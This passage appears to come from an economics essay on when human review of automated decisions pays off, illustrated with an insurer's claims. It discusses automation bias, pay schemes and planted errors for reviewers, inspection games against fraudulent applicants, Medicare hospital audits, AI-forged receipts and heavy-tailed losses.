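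Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. A test session differs from a working day in other ways, so rarity may not account for the whole gap.

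A reviewer of automated decisions usually sees the software's answer first, and the tendency to go along with it is called automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues tested it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with a suggestion supposedly from an AI system. In the main set of 40 mammograms, 12 suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced did so 82% and 45.5% of the time. Wrong suggestions were too common for their rarity to explain these drops in accuracy.

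A $5 review of a medium-risk claim breaks even for society at a detection rate of 0.33. If 0.2 and 0.455 are treated as detection rates, the review would be worth $3 when done by the least experienced group, which is less than it costs, and about $6.80 when done by the most experienced.

In other experiments, people were too reluctant to follow AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. This is compatible with people also following AI too readily. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) distinguishes between how well people can tell good advice from bad and how willing they are to accept advice in general. Someone who is poor at telling good advice from bad will both accept too much bad advice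 and reject too much good advice.

If a firm responds to missed errors by telling its reviewers to be more sceptical, they will overturn more right decisions as well as more wrong ones, unless they also get better at telling the two apart. Medium-risk review can't tolerate many wrongful reversals. In a deception-detection dataset in *Beyond AI advice*, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. People there would have done better by simply accepting more of the AI's advice.

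### Paying reviewers to stay alert

Skimming can also be a sensible choice for a reviewer who knows that 99 decisions in 100 are right, because careful reading may not be worth the effort. Suppose careful reading takes effort k and catches a wrong decision with probability d, while skimming catches nothing. The firm pays the reviewer a bonus B whenever the final decision is right.

A skimmer earns the bonus with probability 1 − p, and a careful reader earns it with probability 1 − p + pd. Care therefore raises the expected bonus by pdB. The reviewer takes care only if that is at least k, so the bonus has to satisfy

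B ≥ k/(pd)

With k at $1 and d at 0.6, the smallest bonus that works is $28 for a high-risk claim, $167 for a medium-risk claim and $1,000 for a low-risk one. The required bonus grows without limit as p approaches zero. The firm also has to pay the bonus on almost every claim, because almost every decision is right whether or not anyone read the file. On a medium-risk claim, it would spend about $166 to reduce an expected loss of $15.

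Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational firm may respond by delaying better AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The initiative also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people then know where to look. The insurer's risk groups work this way, since vigilance costs six times as much on medium-risk claims as on high-risk ones.

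Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that no pay scheme can avoid the problem if pay depends only on how many final answers are right. When pay rises in proportion to correct answers and reviewers don't mind risk, the expected payment must grow at least as fast as 1/p. For more elaborate schemes, such as a prize for a perfect record, they prove a weaker bound that grows with the logarithm of 1/p and so also has no ceiling. If p falls from 1% to 0.1%, the weaker bound (before any adjustment for attitudes to risk) rises by half, whereas 1/p rises tenfold.

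The proof requires that pay never drops below zero. If the insurer could fine a reviewer $167 for every medium-risk error that got through, the incentive would be just as strong, and a careful reviewer would pay only about 67 cents a claim in fines on average. But few people would accept a job in which fines from one bad week could take a month's wages. Reviewers may also care about policyholders, their reputation or keeping their job, which the model leaves out.

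Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* is the best-known experiment on whether people try less when AI gets better. In its model, a recruiter who makes an effort always reaches the right answer, but does so only when the AI leaves enough doubt to justify it. Errors occur only when the AI is somewhere between useless and perfect, because a recruiter with a useless AI always makes the effort and a perfect AI needs no checking. Over part of that range, a more precise AI leads to worse joint decisions.

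Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, on mathematical ability alone. Some had no AI, some had a perfect one, and the rest had an AI that was right about 85% or 75% of the time and knew which of the two they had. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He reports that those with the 85% AI spent less time and effort on the applications, followed its recommendations more automatically and were less accurate than those with the 75% AI. The difference came mainly from experienced recruiters.

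The evidence that reviewers put in less effort with a better AI is stronger than the evidence that they become less accurate. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters made the right interview decision 72.3% of the time with no AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The gap between the two AI groups was clearer in a score that also counted recruiters' confidence, but even that gap was only just statistically significant. The two groups also read differently worded descriptions of their AI, so the 10-point difference in the AIs' accuracy may not be what changed the recruiters' behaviour.

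Collins concludes from the same figures that the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if recruiters had left its recommendations alone. If he is right, they must have overturned at least one in eight of its correct recommendations, and more if they corrected any of the wrong ones. They needed to intervene less, or at least much more selectively.

More accurate software can still lead to worse final decisions, but only if reviewers become much less vigilant. When the insurer reviews every medium-risk claim and d is 0.6, 0.4% of those claims are still wrong after review. If the insurer halves the software's error rate to 0.5%, the share still wrong after review exceeds 0.4% only if d falls below 0.2.

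### Small differences in ability, large differences in checking

Reviewers in these models either read carefully or skim. In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a worker can do a task by hand, give it to the AI and check the result, or give it to the AI and not check. The worker also chooses how much effort to put into checking. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and the worker redoes any task in which a check finds an error. The worker weighs a personal reward for success and a personal penalty for failure against the effort. The employer has more at stake but can't dictate the choice.

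For a given amount of checking, the worker's payoff changes at a constant rate as the share of tasks handed over grows. The best share is therefore none or all, as with the review of identical claims. Two workers of almost equal ability can thus work very differently, with one handing over every task and the other none.

The paper's default numbers show how sharp the switch can be. The worker succeeds at 75% of tasks by hand, and the AI succeeds at 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. For one worker in the range, doing a task by hand also takes effort equivalent to a loss of 1. This worker does everything by hand until their checking ability passes a certain point, then suddenly hands over every task and puts substantial effort into checking, which catches about 35% of the AI's errors. The overall success rate falls from 75% to 74%. At the switch, the worker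 is equally well off because the work takes less effort, but the employer is slightly worse off.

A more accurate AI can lower the overall success rate. Suppose the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%. The worker who is poor at checking now does best for themselves by handing everything to the AI without checking it, and the overall success rate falls from 75% to 70%. The saved effort is worth more to the worker than their own share of the loss from the extra failures, and the employer bears the rest of that loss. This happens even though nobody in the example is lazy, biased or mistaken about the AI.

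Real behaviour is probably smoother. Huang and colleagues show that if handing over a larger share of the work becomes increasingly burdensome to the worker, some workers hand over only part of it, and the change is gradual rather than sudden. They also fit the model to data from one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician got all 14 diagnoses right in 44.7% of cases, compared with 39.5% when using the AI and 36.8% for the AI by itself. With the AI, the clinician took about a third less time and, according to the fitted model, caught only 9% of the AI's errors. This example illustrates how to estimate the model from records, but one clinician reading 38 cases is too little data to confirm it.

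A team's average detection rate can mislead the insurer because it hides differences between reviewers. A rate of 0.6 could mean that ten people each catch 60% of errors, or that six catch every error and four approve everything. Training might completely change how one of those four reviews, but do little for anyone on the first team.

### Cases that people should not decide

A firm can measure how often people decide correctly with an AI's help without modelling why they react to it as they do. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) does this for fact-checking. An AI gives the probability x that a statement is true, and a person sees that figure, looks into the statement and decides whether it is true. V(x) is the share of decisions people get right when the AI's figure is x. It reflects the combined effect of laziness, overconfidence and skill, so nobody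 has to separate them.

The AI alone would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If V(x) is below that, human review makes the decision worse, and the firm should automate it. For the insurer, this happens when reviewers reverse more correct decisions than wrong ones. Suppose the AI's answer has a 95% chance of being right. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors fixes 3% of all such cases. If the reviewer also reverses more than about 3.2% of the correct answers, the review does more harm than good, even if the reviewer's time is free.

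Participants recruited online first judged 30 statements each, and their answers were used to estimate V(x). They were right less often than the AI alone when it was confident either way, but more often when it was unsure. The best policy therefore automated the confident cases and sent the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's figure. In a second stage, participants worked under five policies, and the accuracy of each was within 1.6 percentage points of the forecast from the first stage. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the AI, and showing people the AI's figure on the uncertain cases made almost no difference.

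These results also bear on Dell'Acqua's argument. Agarwal and colleagues find that people made less effort when the AI looked confident, but the harm from this was too small to outweigh the benefit of better information. When people had to make every decision, they did best when they could see the AI's full assessment. They relied too little on the AI, mainly because they were overconfident in what they had found out themselves.

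The method assumes that accuracy on a case depends only on the AI's confidence in that case, not on the other cases in the queue. The rare-target experiments give some reason to doubt this over a long shift, and 30 or 40 statements are too few to test it. If the assumption is wrong, the policy probably works better than estimated. Automating the cases where the AI is confident makes mistakes more common in the remaining queue, which should help people find them.

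The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. When the researchers replaced its assessments with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, the best policy still sent a substantial though much smaller share of statements to people. But that policy was negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

### Planted errors, steadier queues and blind judgement

Airport screeners almost never see a weapon, so airports use software that projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. The software then displays a message saying that the image was a test. This gives screeners more to find and lets their employer measure how often they spot the test images.

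Yin and colleagues use the same idea to solve the pay problem. The firm secretly replaces a fraction ρ of the software's outputs with wrong ones and pays a bonus b each time a reviewer catches one. Careful reading now raises expected pay by ρdb, so the bonus only has to satisfy

b ≥ k/(ρd)

The bonus needed no longer depends on the error probability p. If the insurer plants errors in 5% of the files and careful reading still costs the reviewer $1 in effort, a bonus of $33 is enough. Reviewers earn it on 3% of files, so it costs an average of $1 a file, however good the software becomes. Handling the planted files adds roughly 30 cents per real claim, before the cost of making them. On medium-risk claims, planting also raises the share of files reviewers see that contain a wrong decision from 1% to about 6%, which should help their attention as well as their motivation.

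The remedy works only if reviewers can't recognise a planted error without doing the check. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that the software made and people later corrected. The firm also has to stop a planted error from taking effect if the reviewer misses it. Reviewers who expect more errors may also start to see errors that aren't there. On medium-risk claims, overturning one correct decision in 370 would cancel society's gain. In simulations, the scheme cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 70% to 80%, but the simulated reviewers responded to incentives exactly as the theory assumes. The paper includes no trial with human reviewers.

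Planted errors are useful even without a bonus because they measure d directly. If reviewers catch 600 of 1,000, the insurer can be 95% confident that d for errors of that kind is between about 0.57 and 0.63. The rate for real errors may be lower, because mistakes that the software and the reviewers both tend to miss are hard to plant.

Shorter queues reduce reviewers' workload. In a second radar experiment, Kaza and colleagues compared two ways of referring some of the 30 objects in each batch to a person. One always referred seven at random. The other chose the objects for which a referral helped most and rarely referred more than nine. The second method led to a clearly lower total penalty for mistakes, with about the same amount of human work. In their simulations, referring a fixed number of well-chosen cases worked almost as well as letting the number vary from batch to batch, so a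 firm can give reviewers a steady workload with little loss in performance.

Another remedy is to have people judge the case before they see the AI's answer. The method in *Beyond AI advice* collects a human and an AI judgement independently, accepts the answer if the two agree and asks a second person if they don't. Across the datasets in the paper, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. But that is easy to beat when people use the advice badly. On the deception task, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%. If everyone's errors were independent, the method would be right about 69% of the time, much less often than the AI alone.

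The insurer would run into the same difficulty. Suppose its reviewers, working blind, decide 90% of claims correctly, and their errors are independent of the software's and of each other's. The effect depends on how often the software is wrong:

| Claims | Wrong with software alone | Wrong after blind review and a tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 6% | 2.1% |
| Medium-risk | 1% | 1.2% |

The method removes two thirds of the errors on high-risk claims but adds some on medium-risk claims. This is because the first reviewer is wrong in eleven out of twelve disagreements with the software, and the second reviewer sometimes makes the same mistake. Blind judgement suits decisions on which people are nearly as accurate as the software. It costs more than an ordinary review because the reviewer has to start from scratch.

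### What it is worth to raise the detection rate

If long queues or boredom halved the detection rate for medium-risk claims, from 0.6 to 0.3, a review would prevent an average loss of $4.50, less than the $5 it costs. The insurer could drop those reviews, which would save society 50 cents a claim, or spend money to restore the old rate. At 0.6, a review prevents an average loss of $9, which is $4 more than it costs, so restoring the rate would be better for society than dropping the reviews if it cost less than $4 a claim. If planted errors restored the rate for $1.30 a claim, the gain would be $2.70 a claim, or about $800,000 a year for the whole group.

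The insurer wouldn't make that investment out of self-interest alone. It bears $600 per error, so even a reviewer who caught every mistake would save it only $6 on a medium-risk claim, leaving $1 to spend on making the reviewer that accurate. On high-risk claims, the insurer's interests are closer to society's, because raising d from 0.3 to 0.6 is worth $10.80 a claim to the insurer and $27 to society. Planted errors would save the insurer several times what they cost on these claims, so it would have reason to adopt them without outside pressure.

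## Applicants who adapt to the chance of being checked

In the examples so far, the software's errors have been equally common whether the insurer reviews every claim or none. But some wrong decisions happen because an applicant invents a treatment or inflates a bill and the software approves the claim. People are more likely to try this if they don't expect anyone to check, so the error probability (p) depends on the review rate (r). Reviewing some claims can therefore prevent errors in claims that nobody reviews.

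Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. An inspector decides whether to check, an inspectee decides whether to break the rules, and each considers what the other is likely to do. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to the arms control problems of the 1960s and lists auditing and insurance among its later uses.

### The insurer and the applicant

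Suppose a false claim gains the applicant $2,000 if the insurer pays it. If a reviewer detects it, the insurer pays nothing and the applicant owes the state a penalty of $4,000. A review still costs $5 and detects 60% of false claims. This table shows what each side gains or loses on average, compared with an honest claim that nobody reviews:

| | Honest claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Insurer reviews** | Insurer −$5, applicant $0 | Insurer −$805, applicant −$1,600 |
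| **Insurer doesn't review** | Insurer $0, applicant $0 | Insurer −$2,000, applicant +$2,000 |

The $805 is the $5 cost of the review plus $800, the expected cost of a 40% chance of paying out $2,000 anyway. The applicant's −$1,600 is the expected value of a 40% chance of gaining $2,000 and a 60% chance of losing $4,000.

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the insurer always reviews, applicants are honest, so the insurer would save money by not reviewing. If it never reviews, applicants cheat, so reviewing becomes worth its cost. The only equilibrium is mixed, with each side choosing at random, using probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its two options.

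Let G be the gain from a false claim and F the penalty. The applicant is indifferent when

(1 − rd)G − rdF = 0

which gives r = G/[d(G + F)], or 2,000 ÷ (0.6 × 6,000) = 56%. Below that rate, cheating pays on average.

Let q be the share of claims that are false. A review costs c and saves G with probability qd, so the insurer is indifferent when

q = c/(dG)

or 5 ÷ (0.6 × 2,000) = 0.42%. This is the break-even error probability from the rule for a single decision, with $2,000 as the loss. In the inspection game, the share of false claims tends towards it. If 1% of claims were false, a review would save $12 on average, so the insurer would review more until cheating stopped paying. If only 0.1% were false, a review would save $1.20, so the insurer would cut back and cheating would pay again.

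In equilibrium, each side's behaviour depends on what the other side stands to gain or lose, so raising the penalty to $10,000 cuts the review rate to 28% but leaves the share of false claims at 0.42%. The insurer is no better off, because it spends $1.39 less per claim on reviews but loses $1.39 more to false claims that get through. Halving the cost of a review halves the share of false claims, to 0.21%, without changing the review rate. Improving detection to d = 0.9 lowers the review rate to 37% and the share of false claims to 0.28%.

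Most applicants would probably never file a false claim, whatever their chance of being checked. This doesn't affect the result as long as the people who would cheat file more than 0.42% of all claims. If they file fewer, reviewing isn't worth its cost, and they can all cheat without being checked.

### Announcing the rate in advance

In 1966, the game theorist Michael Maschler pointed out that an inspector can do better by committing to an inspection rate before the inspectee acts. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) has the inspector decide when to inspect with a roulette wheel or similar device whose odds the inspectee can verify. He proves that the inspector should inspect at the same rate as in the mixed equilibrium, but the inspectee now complies. At exactly 56% the applicant is still indifferent, so in practice the insurer would announce a slightly higher rate.

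Review then costs the insurer $2.78 per claim, and nobody files a false one. Without commitment, the insurer expects to lose $8.33 per claim whether it reviews the claim ($5 for the review plus $3.33 for fraud that reviewers miss) or not ($2,000 × 0.42%). If all 1,000,000 of its claims were of this kind, commitment would save about $5.6 million a year. Commitment also makes the penalty useful, since with a $10,000 penalty the insurer could deter false claims for $1.39 per claim.

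The promise is hard to keep because, once applicants believe it, the insurer pays for about 556,000 reviews a year and finds no fraud. A manager following the rule for a single decision would stop the reviews, since p is zero, and save $2.78 million in the first year. Applicants who foresee this will not believe the promise. Von Stengel concedes that an inspector who cannot commit would not inspect people who obey the rules.

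An insurer could make the promise more credible by having an outside auditor publish the actual review rate, or writing the rate into a contract that it can't easily change. Planting errors would also help, because reviewers could still earn bonuses after real fraud had disappeared. The insurer would still have to be willing to pay for a programme that recovers nothing.

Applicants who can tell when the checking is over cause another problem. In von Stengel's main model, the inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over several periods, and the party being inspected can count them. Suppose an insurer can check a clinic's bills in only one of three months, the check always finds false billing, and the penalty is twice the gain. His formula gives a 20% chance of a check in the first month, 25% in the second if the check hasn't been used, and 100% in the third if it still hasn't.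 If the insurer commits to its inspection strategy in advance, the clinic bills honestly for as long as a check is still possible, then cheats in every remaining month. He suggests agreeing on an overall frequency of inspections as an alternative to a fixed number.

### Fines, random audits and risk scores

Much of the economic theory of enforcement divides over whether the enforcer can commit in advance to a rate of checking. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) assumes it can. In his model, offenders compare what they gain from a crime with the punishment they expect, and society chooses both the punishment and the chance of conviction. Catching people is expensive and fining them is cheap, so his analysis favours high fines and few checks. The same reasoning supports higher damages when the chance of being held liable is low. With a penalty of $100,000, the insurer could deter fraud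 by reviewing 3.3% of claims, at a cost of 16 cents a claim. But few applicants could pay that much, and a reviewer's mistake could ruin an honest one.

Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) examines what contract two people should sign when one knows something the other must pay to find out. When each report is either always or never checked, the best contract resembles a loan. The borrower makes a fixed payment without being investigated, but if the borrower claims to be unable to pay, the lender always investigates. Under a similar contract, an insurer would pay a flat amount for small claims without review and check every larger claim.

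Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png allowed checks to be random in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989), and found that random checks do better than guaranteed ones and that people shown to be honest by an audit should be rewarded. The intuition for randomness is the same as in the insurer's case, where a 56% chance of review already makes cheating unprofitable, so reviewing the other 44% of claims would add nothing. Both models assume that whoever does the checking will keep to the contract afterwards.

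*The Tax Compliance Game* (1986), by Michael Graetz, Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde, drops that assumption. Its tax authority decides whom to audit after the returns arrive and cares only about net revenue. Some taxpayers are always honest, and the rest cheat if they expect to gain from it. The outcome resembles the insurer's mixed equilibrium, except that higher fines reduce cheating, because the authority collects them. If the insurer kept the $4,000 penalty, each detected claim would be worth $6,000 to it, and false claims would settle at 0.14%. A $10,000 penalty would reduce them to 0.07%.

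Computer scientists study a related problem called strategic classification, in which people change what they tell a scoring system to get a better decision. Andrew Estornell, Sanmay Das and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik added audits in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2021). They found that when the decision depends on whether a score passes a threshold, the best policy gives everyone who could benefit from lying the same chance of being audited. If an insurer instead reviews only the claims with the highest risk scores, an applicant who learns what a low-risk claim looks like can safely file a false one, and low-risk claims won't stay low-risk for long.

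Spot checks that are frequent enough to measure errors may be much too rare to deter anyone. If the insurer randomly reviewed 5% of the claims that look safe, it would need a penalty of about $65,000 to make a $2,000 fraud unprofitable.

### Whether harsher penalties reduce cheating

The political scientist George Tsebelis generalized the odd result about penalties. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989), he calls treating a rational opponent as part of nature the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy." Police, unlike the weather, can respond to what people do, such as how they drive. Tsebelis (1990) concludes that, under a wide range of conditions, harsher penalties have no effect on crime in equilibrium. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, gets the same result from two richer models, one in which neither side is fully informed about the other and one with more than two options.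 In all of these models, a harsher penalty changes what the police do rather than how much crime there is.

Critics have mostly attacked the argument's assumptions. Tullock (1995), in *Further Comments on Penalty and Crime*, says it assumes that police are unsupervised and can undermine what the legislature intended, which he considers false. If supervisors can hold the police to a patrol rate, the situation is closer to Maschler's game with commitment, where harsher penalties make a given amount of checking more effective.

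Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, call the result misleading because the two sides' payoffs are not independent, particularly in tax evasion. The fine that hurts the taxpayer also gives the authority a reason to audit.

Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen argued in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* (1992) that large changes in a penalty can matter even where small ones don't. In the insurer's case, if the penalty is below $1,333, a false claim is profitable even if the insurer reviews every file, because reviewers miss 40% of false claims. At a penalty of $1,000, everyone willing to cheat would therefore do so. Raising the penalty to $2,000 would cut cheating to 0.42% of claims, but raising it from $4,000 to $10,000 would not change the amount of cheating.

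These replies do not refute Tsebelis's mathematics, but they limit its application to cases in which the inspector can change the rate of checking freely, gains nothing from the penalty, and checks only when a check is likely to be worth its cost. A claims department that reports only the fraud it catches nearly meets these conditions.

Laboratory experiments support half of his prediction. In Heiko Rauhut's *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009), some participants could steal money from one another, and others, acting as inspectors, could pay to catch them. Inspectors checked less when punishments were harsher, as the theory predicts, but people also stole less, which it doesn't predict. Daniele Nosenzo and colleagues tested a workplace version in *Encouraging Compliance* (2014). In theory, fines would reduce cheating in their game, and bonuses for people found to be complying would increase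 it, because bonuses make inspections more expensive. Fines did reduce cheating, but the effect of bonuses was much weaker than predicted. People in these experiments seem to respond more to their own incentives than to how those incentives should change the other side's behaviour.

### Audits of Danish taxpayers

The Danish tax authority ran a much larger test with real money, described in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011). The authority took a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns, thoroughly audited a random half of them, and did not audit the rest. Before the next returns were due, it also sent randomly chosen taxpayers letters announcing either a 50% or a 100% chance of an audit.

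The first audits found very little evasion on income that employers and banks report to the tax authority, and a great deal on income that only the taxpayer reports. Both the audits and the letters led people to declare more self-reported income the following year, but neither affected income that third parties report. Each dollar of tax adjustments from the audits deterred another 42 cents of evasion, according to the summary in Shi's *Monitoring for Waste* (2023).

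The letters resemble Maschler's announced review rate, and people responded to them. But most people had no opportunity to cheat on most of their income, so the answer to the title's question is closer to "unable" than "unwilling". Similarly, a patient can falsify little when a hospital sends its bill directly to the insurer. Reviews meant to deter patients should therefore focus on what only the patient reports, although a hospital can falsify its own bills.

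### Audits of American hospitals

Shi's study is closer to the insurer's situation because it covers claims for medical care. From 2011, the US public scheme Medicare had four private firms, each in its own region, audit hospital stays that might have been unnecessary. An algorithm flagged suspicious claims, and a nurse or medical coder then usually checked the patient's records. These audits came after payment, but they gave hospitals a reason to be careful about what they claimed, as reviews do.

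Hospitals that attract more audits may differ from others in many ways, so Shi compared hospitals within 100 miles of each other on opposite sides of a border between audit regions. Some auditing firms were far more aggressive than others. One hospital in Oklahoma had 1.44% of its admissions audited, while its neighbours in Kansas averaged 5.42%. To separate the firm's aggressiveness from the hospital's own record, she predicted each hospital's audit rate from the rate at other hospitals in the same state.

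An audit rate one percentage point higher in 2011 led to about 2% fewer admissions by 2012. Medicare saved $24 to $29 for every dollar it spent on the audits. Deterred admissions made up 89% of the savings, and payments reclaimed from hospitals made up the other 11%. Policymakers counted only the reclaimed payments when judging whether the programme was worth its cost, so they overlooked most of its benefit. A manager who cuts reviews because they rarely find anything likewise ignores what the reviews deter.

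Fewer admissions are a saving only if the patients didn't need them. To test this, Shi used a 2013 rule that exempted stays spanning two midnights from these audits. Patients who reached an emergency department just after midnight were less likely to stay through two midnights than those who arrived just before, so their admissions were more likely to be audited. Florida hospitals became less likely to admit them, by up to 25% for patients of medium severity. Yet these patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. This evidence is reassuring but incomplete, since the data didn't record deaths.

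Responding cost hospitals $178 to $218 in administration for every $1,000 that Medicare saved, mostly as a one-time expense in 2011. Some bought software that checks whether an admission is medically necessary, and the reduction in emergency admissions came mainly from hospitals that already had it. Many of the unnecessary stays were probably mistakes rather than fraud. A chance of being checked can therefore reduce p even when applicants are honest, by giving them a reason to take more care.

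Two findings don't fit the inspection game well. First, admissions fell even though the auditors imposed no penalty beyond repayment. In the insurer's example, cheating would be worthwhile at any review rate without a further penalty, because reviewers miss some false claims and a detected one costs the applicant nothing. A hospital, however, has already spent money treating the patient, so it loses money if it has to return the payment. Second, admissions stayed lower after Medicare scaled the audits back. In the game, cheating returns as soon as the inspector checks less often, but a hospital that has bought software and retrained its staff has little reason to undo the change.

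Deterrence could make it worthwhile for the insurer to review low-risk claims. Reviewing one costs $5 and directly prevents only $1.50 of loss, so the review would break even if deterrence saved another $3.50, just over twice the direct saving. In Shi's study, deterrence added about eight times the direct saving. That ratio probably doesn't apply here, because Medicare's auditors picked suspicious claims from hospitals that bill constantly, whereas a patient may claim once a year. Deterring applicants also doesn't prevent wrongful refusals, which account for a large part of the harm from the insurer's errors.

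### Documents made with AI

Generative AI makes false evidence easier to produce and possibly harder to detect. In October 2025, the *Financial Times* reported figures from AppZen, a company that sells software for checking expense claims. AI-generated receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents it identified in September 2025, compared with none a year earlier. AppZen profits from concern about fraud, and its figure includes only the forgeries its software caught. The figure also doesn't show that fraud has increased, since some of the people who submitted AI-generated receipts might otherwise have altered real ones by hand.

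Honest documents can become less informative too. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied cover letters on an online marketplace for freelance work. Before language models became widely available, employers favoured carefully tailored letters, and workers who sent them were more likely to finish the job. Afterwards, employers could learn much less from the letters. The researchers estimate that if written applications carried no information, employers would hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

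In the inspection game, AI's effect on detection seems to matter more than its effect on the cost of forgery. If the penalty for fraud is $4,000 and faking the evidence for a $2,000 claim used to cost $200 in time and effort, a 50% review rate was enough to deter fraud. If AI cuts the cost of forgery to nothing, the necessary rate rises to 56%. But if better forgeries also halve the detection rate, to 30%, even reviewing every claim won't deter fraud unless the penalty rises to at least $4,667. With a $10,000 penalty, a 56% review rate would again be enough, but only if the insurer committed to it. Otherwise, 0.83% of claims would be false, twice the share before detection got worse.

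## Rare errors that cause most of the loss

The $1,500 cost of an uncorrected error used so far is an average, and individual errors can differ enormously. A wrongly refused blood test may cost a patient a few hundred dollars, while a wrongly refused operation can leave someone disabled. If a few very large errors account for much of the total loss, statisticians say the losses have a heavy tail. It is then hard for a firm to estimate its average loss per error from experience.

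### The Pareto distribution

The usual model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, define it by a minimum loss θ and a tail exponent α. The chance that a loss exceeds x is

P(loss > x) = (θ/x)^α

for any x above θ. The smaller α is, the heavier the tail. The median loss is θ × 2^(1/α). The mean is αθ/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise.

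Suppose the insurer's errors have a minimum loss of $250 and a tail exponent of 1.2. The mean loss is still $1,500, but the median is only about $445. The worst 1% of errors cost at least $11,600 each and $69,600 on average, and they account for about 46% of the total loss.

| Loss from one error | Share of errors | Share of all loss |
|---|---|---|
| $250 to $1,000 | 81% | 24% |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 18% | 28% |
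| $10,000 to $100,000 | 1.1% | 18% |
| Over $100,000 | 0.08% | 30% |

The break-even rule depends only on the average loss a review prevents. For society, that average is still $9 for a medium-risk claim, more than the $5 a review costs. To apply the rule, the insurer has to know the average, which is difficult.

### What a firm learns from its own errors

Suppose the insurer wants to follow society's break-even rule and estimates L from 100 past errors whose full cost it knows. There is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none of them reached the 1-in-100 level of $11,600. Losses below that level contribute only $804 to the mean. If the insurer counted only those losses, reviewing a medium-risk claim would seem to be worth $4.82 (0.01 × 0.6 × $804), and the insurer would drop the review.

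Most firms would be luckier than that. The median firm would get an average of roughly $1,000, which is a third too low but still above the $833 at which these reviews break even. About one firm in four would get an average below $833 and mistakenly stop reviewing medium-risk claims.

The sample mean is unbiased in the usual statistical sense whenever the true mean is finite, although Nassim Taleb calls it biased under heavy tails in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). About five firms in six would underestimate the insurer's L, but the rest would overestimate it by enough that the average across all firms would be right. Cirillo and Taleb simulated a similar case, with a true mean of 5,940, in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk* (2016). One sample of 1,000 losses averaged 3,516, but the average over 1,000 such samples was 5,882.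 The lack of bias is little help to a firm that has only its own history to estimate from.

Data on more errors improves the estimate only slowly. With α at 1.2, the typical mistake in the estimate shrinks with the sixth root of the number of errors, so halving it takes 64 times as many errors. Even if the insurer knew the cost of 10,000 errors, the median estimate would be only about $1,270.

A firm can do better by fitting a Pareto distribution to its losses and calculating the mean from α, as Taleb recommends. But 100 errors are too few for this method too. If the best estimate of α were 1.2, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.96 to 1.44, and the mean could be anything from $825 to infinity.

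### How heavy measured tails are

The best evidence comes from banks' operational losses, which result from failed processes, people or systems and so resemble the errors that review is meant to catch. Marco Moscadelli's *The Modelling of Operational Risk* (2004) covers more than 47,000 such losses from 89 banks. He fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, a more flexible relative of the Pareto, to the losses above a high threshold in each of eight business lines. The exponents ranged from about 0.7 to 1.2. Six of the eight were below 1, which implies an infinite mean, but only two were significantly below 1 by Chen and Wang's count, and three by Cirillo and Taleb's.

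Pooling data from banks of different sizes could make the tail look heavier than it is at any one bank. De Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan examined banks one at a time in *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques* and still found that a Pareto-type distribution suited most business lines and event types. *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk* (2006), by Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, considers what infinite-mean models imply for risk management. One consequence, which Cirillo and Taleb take from that paper, is that a single loss can wipe out a bank's minimum capital.

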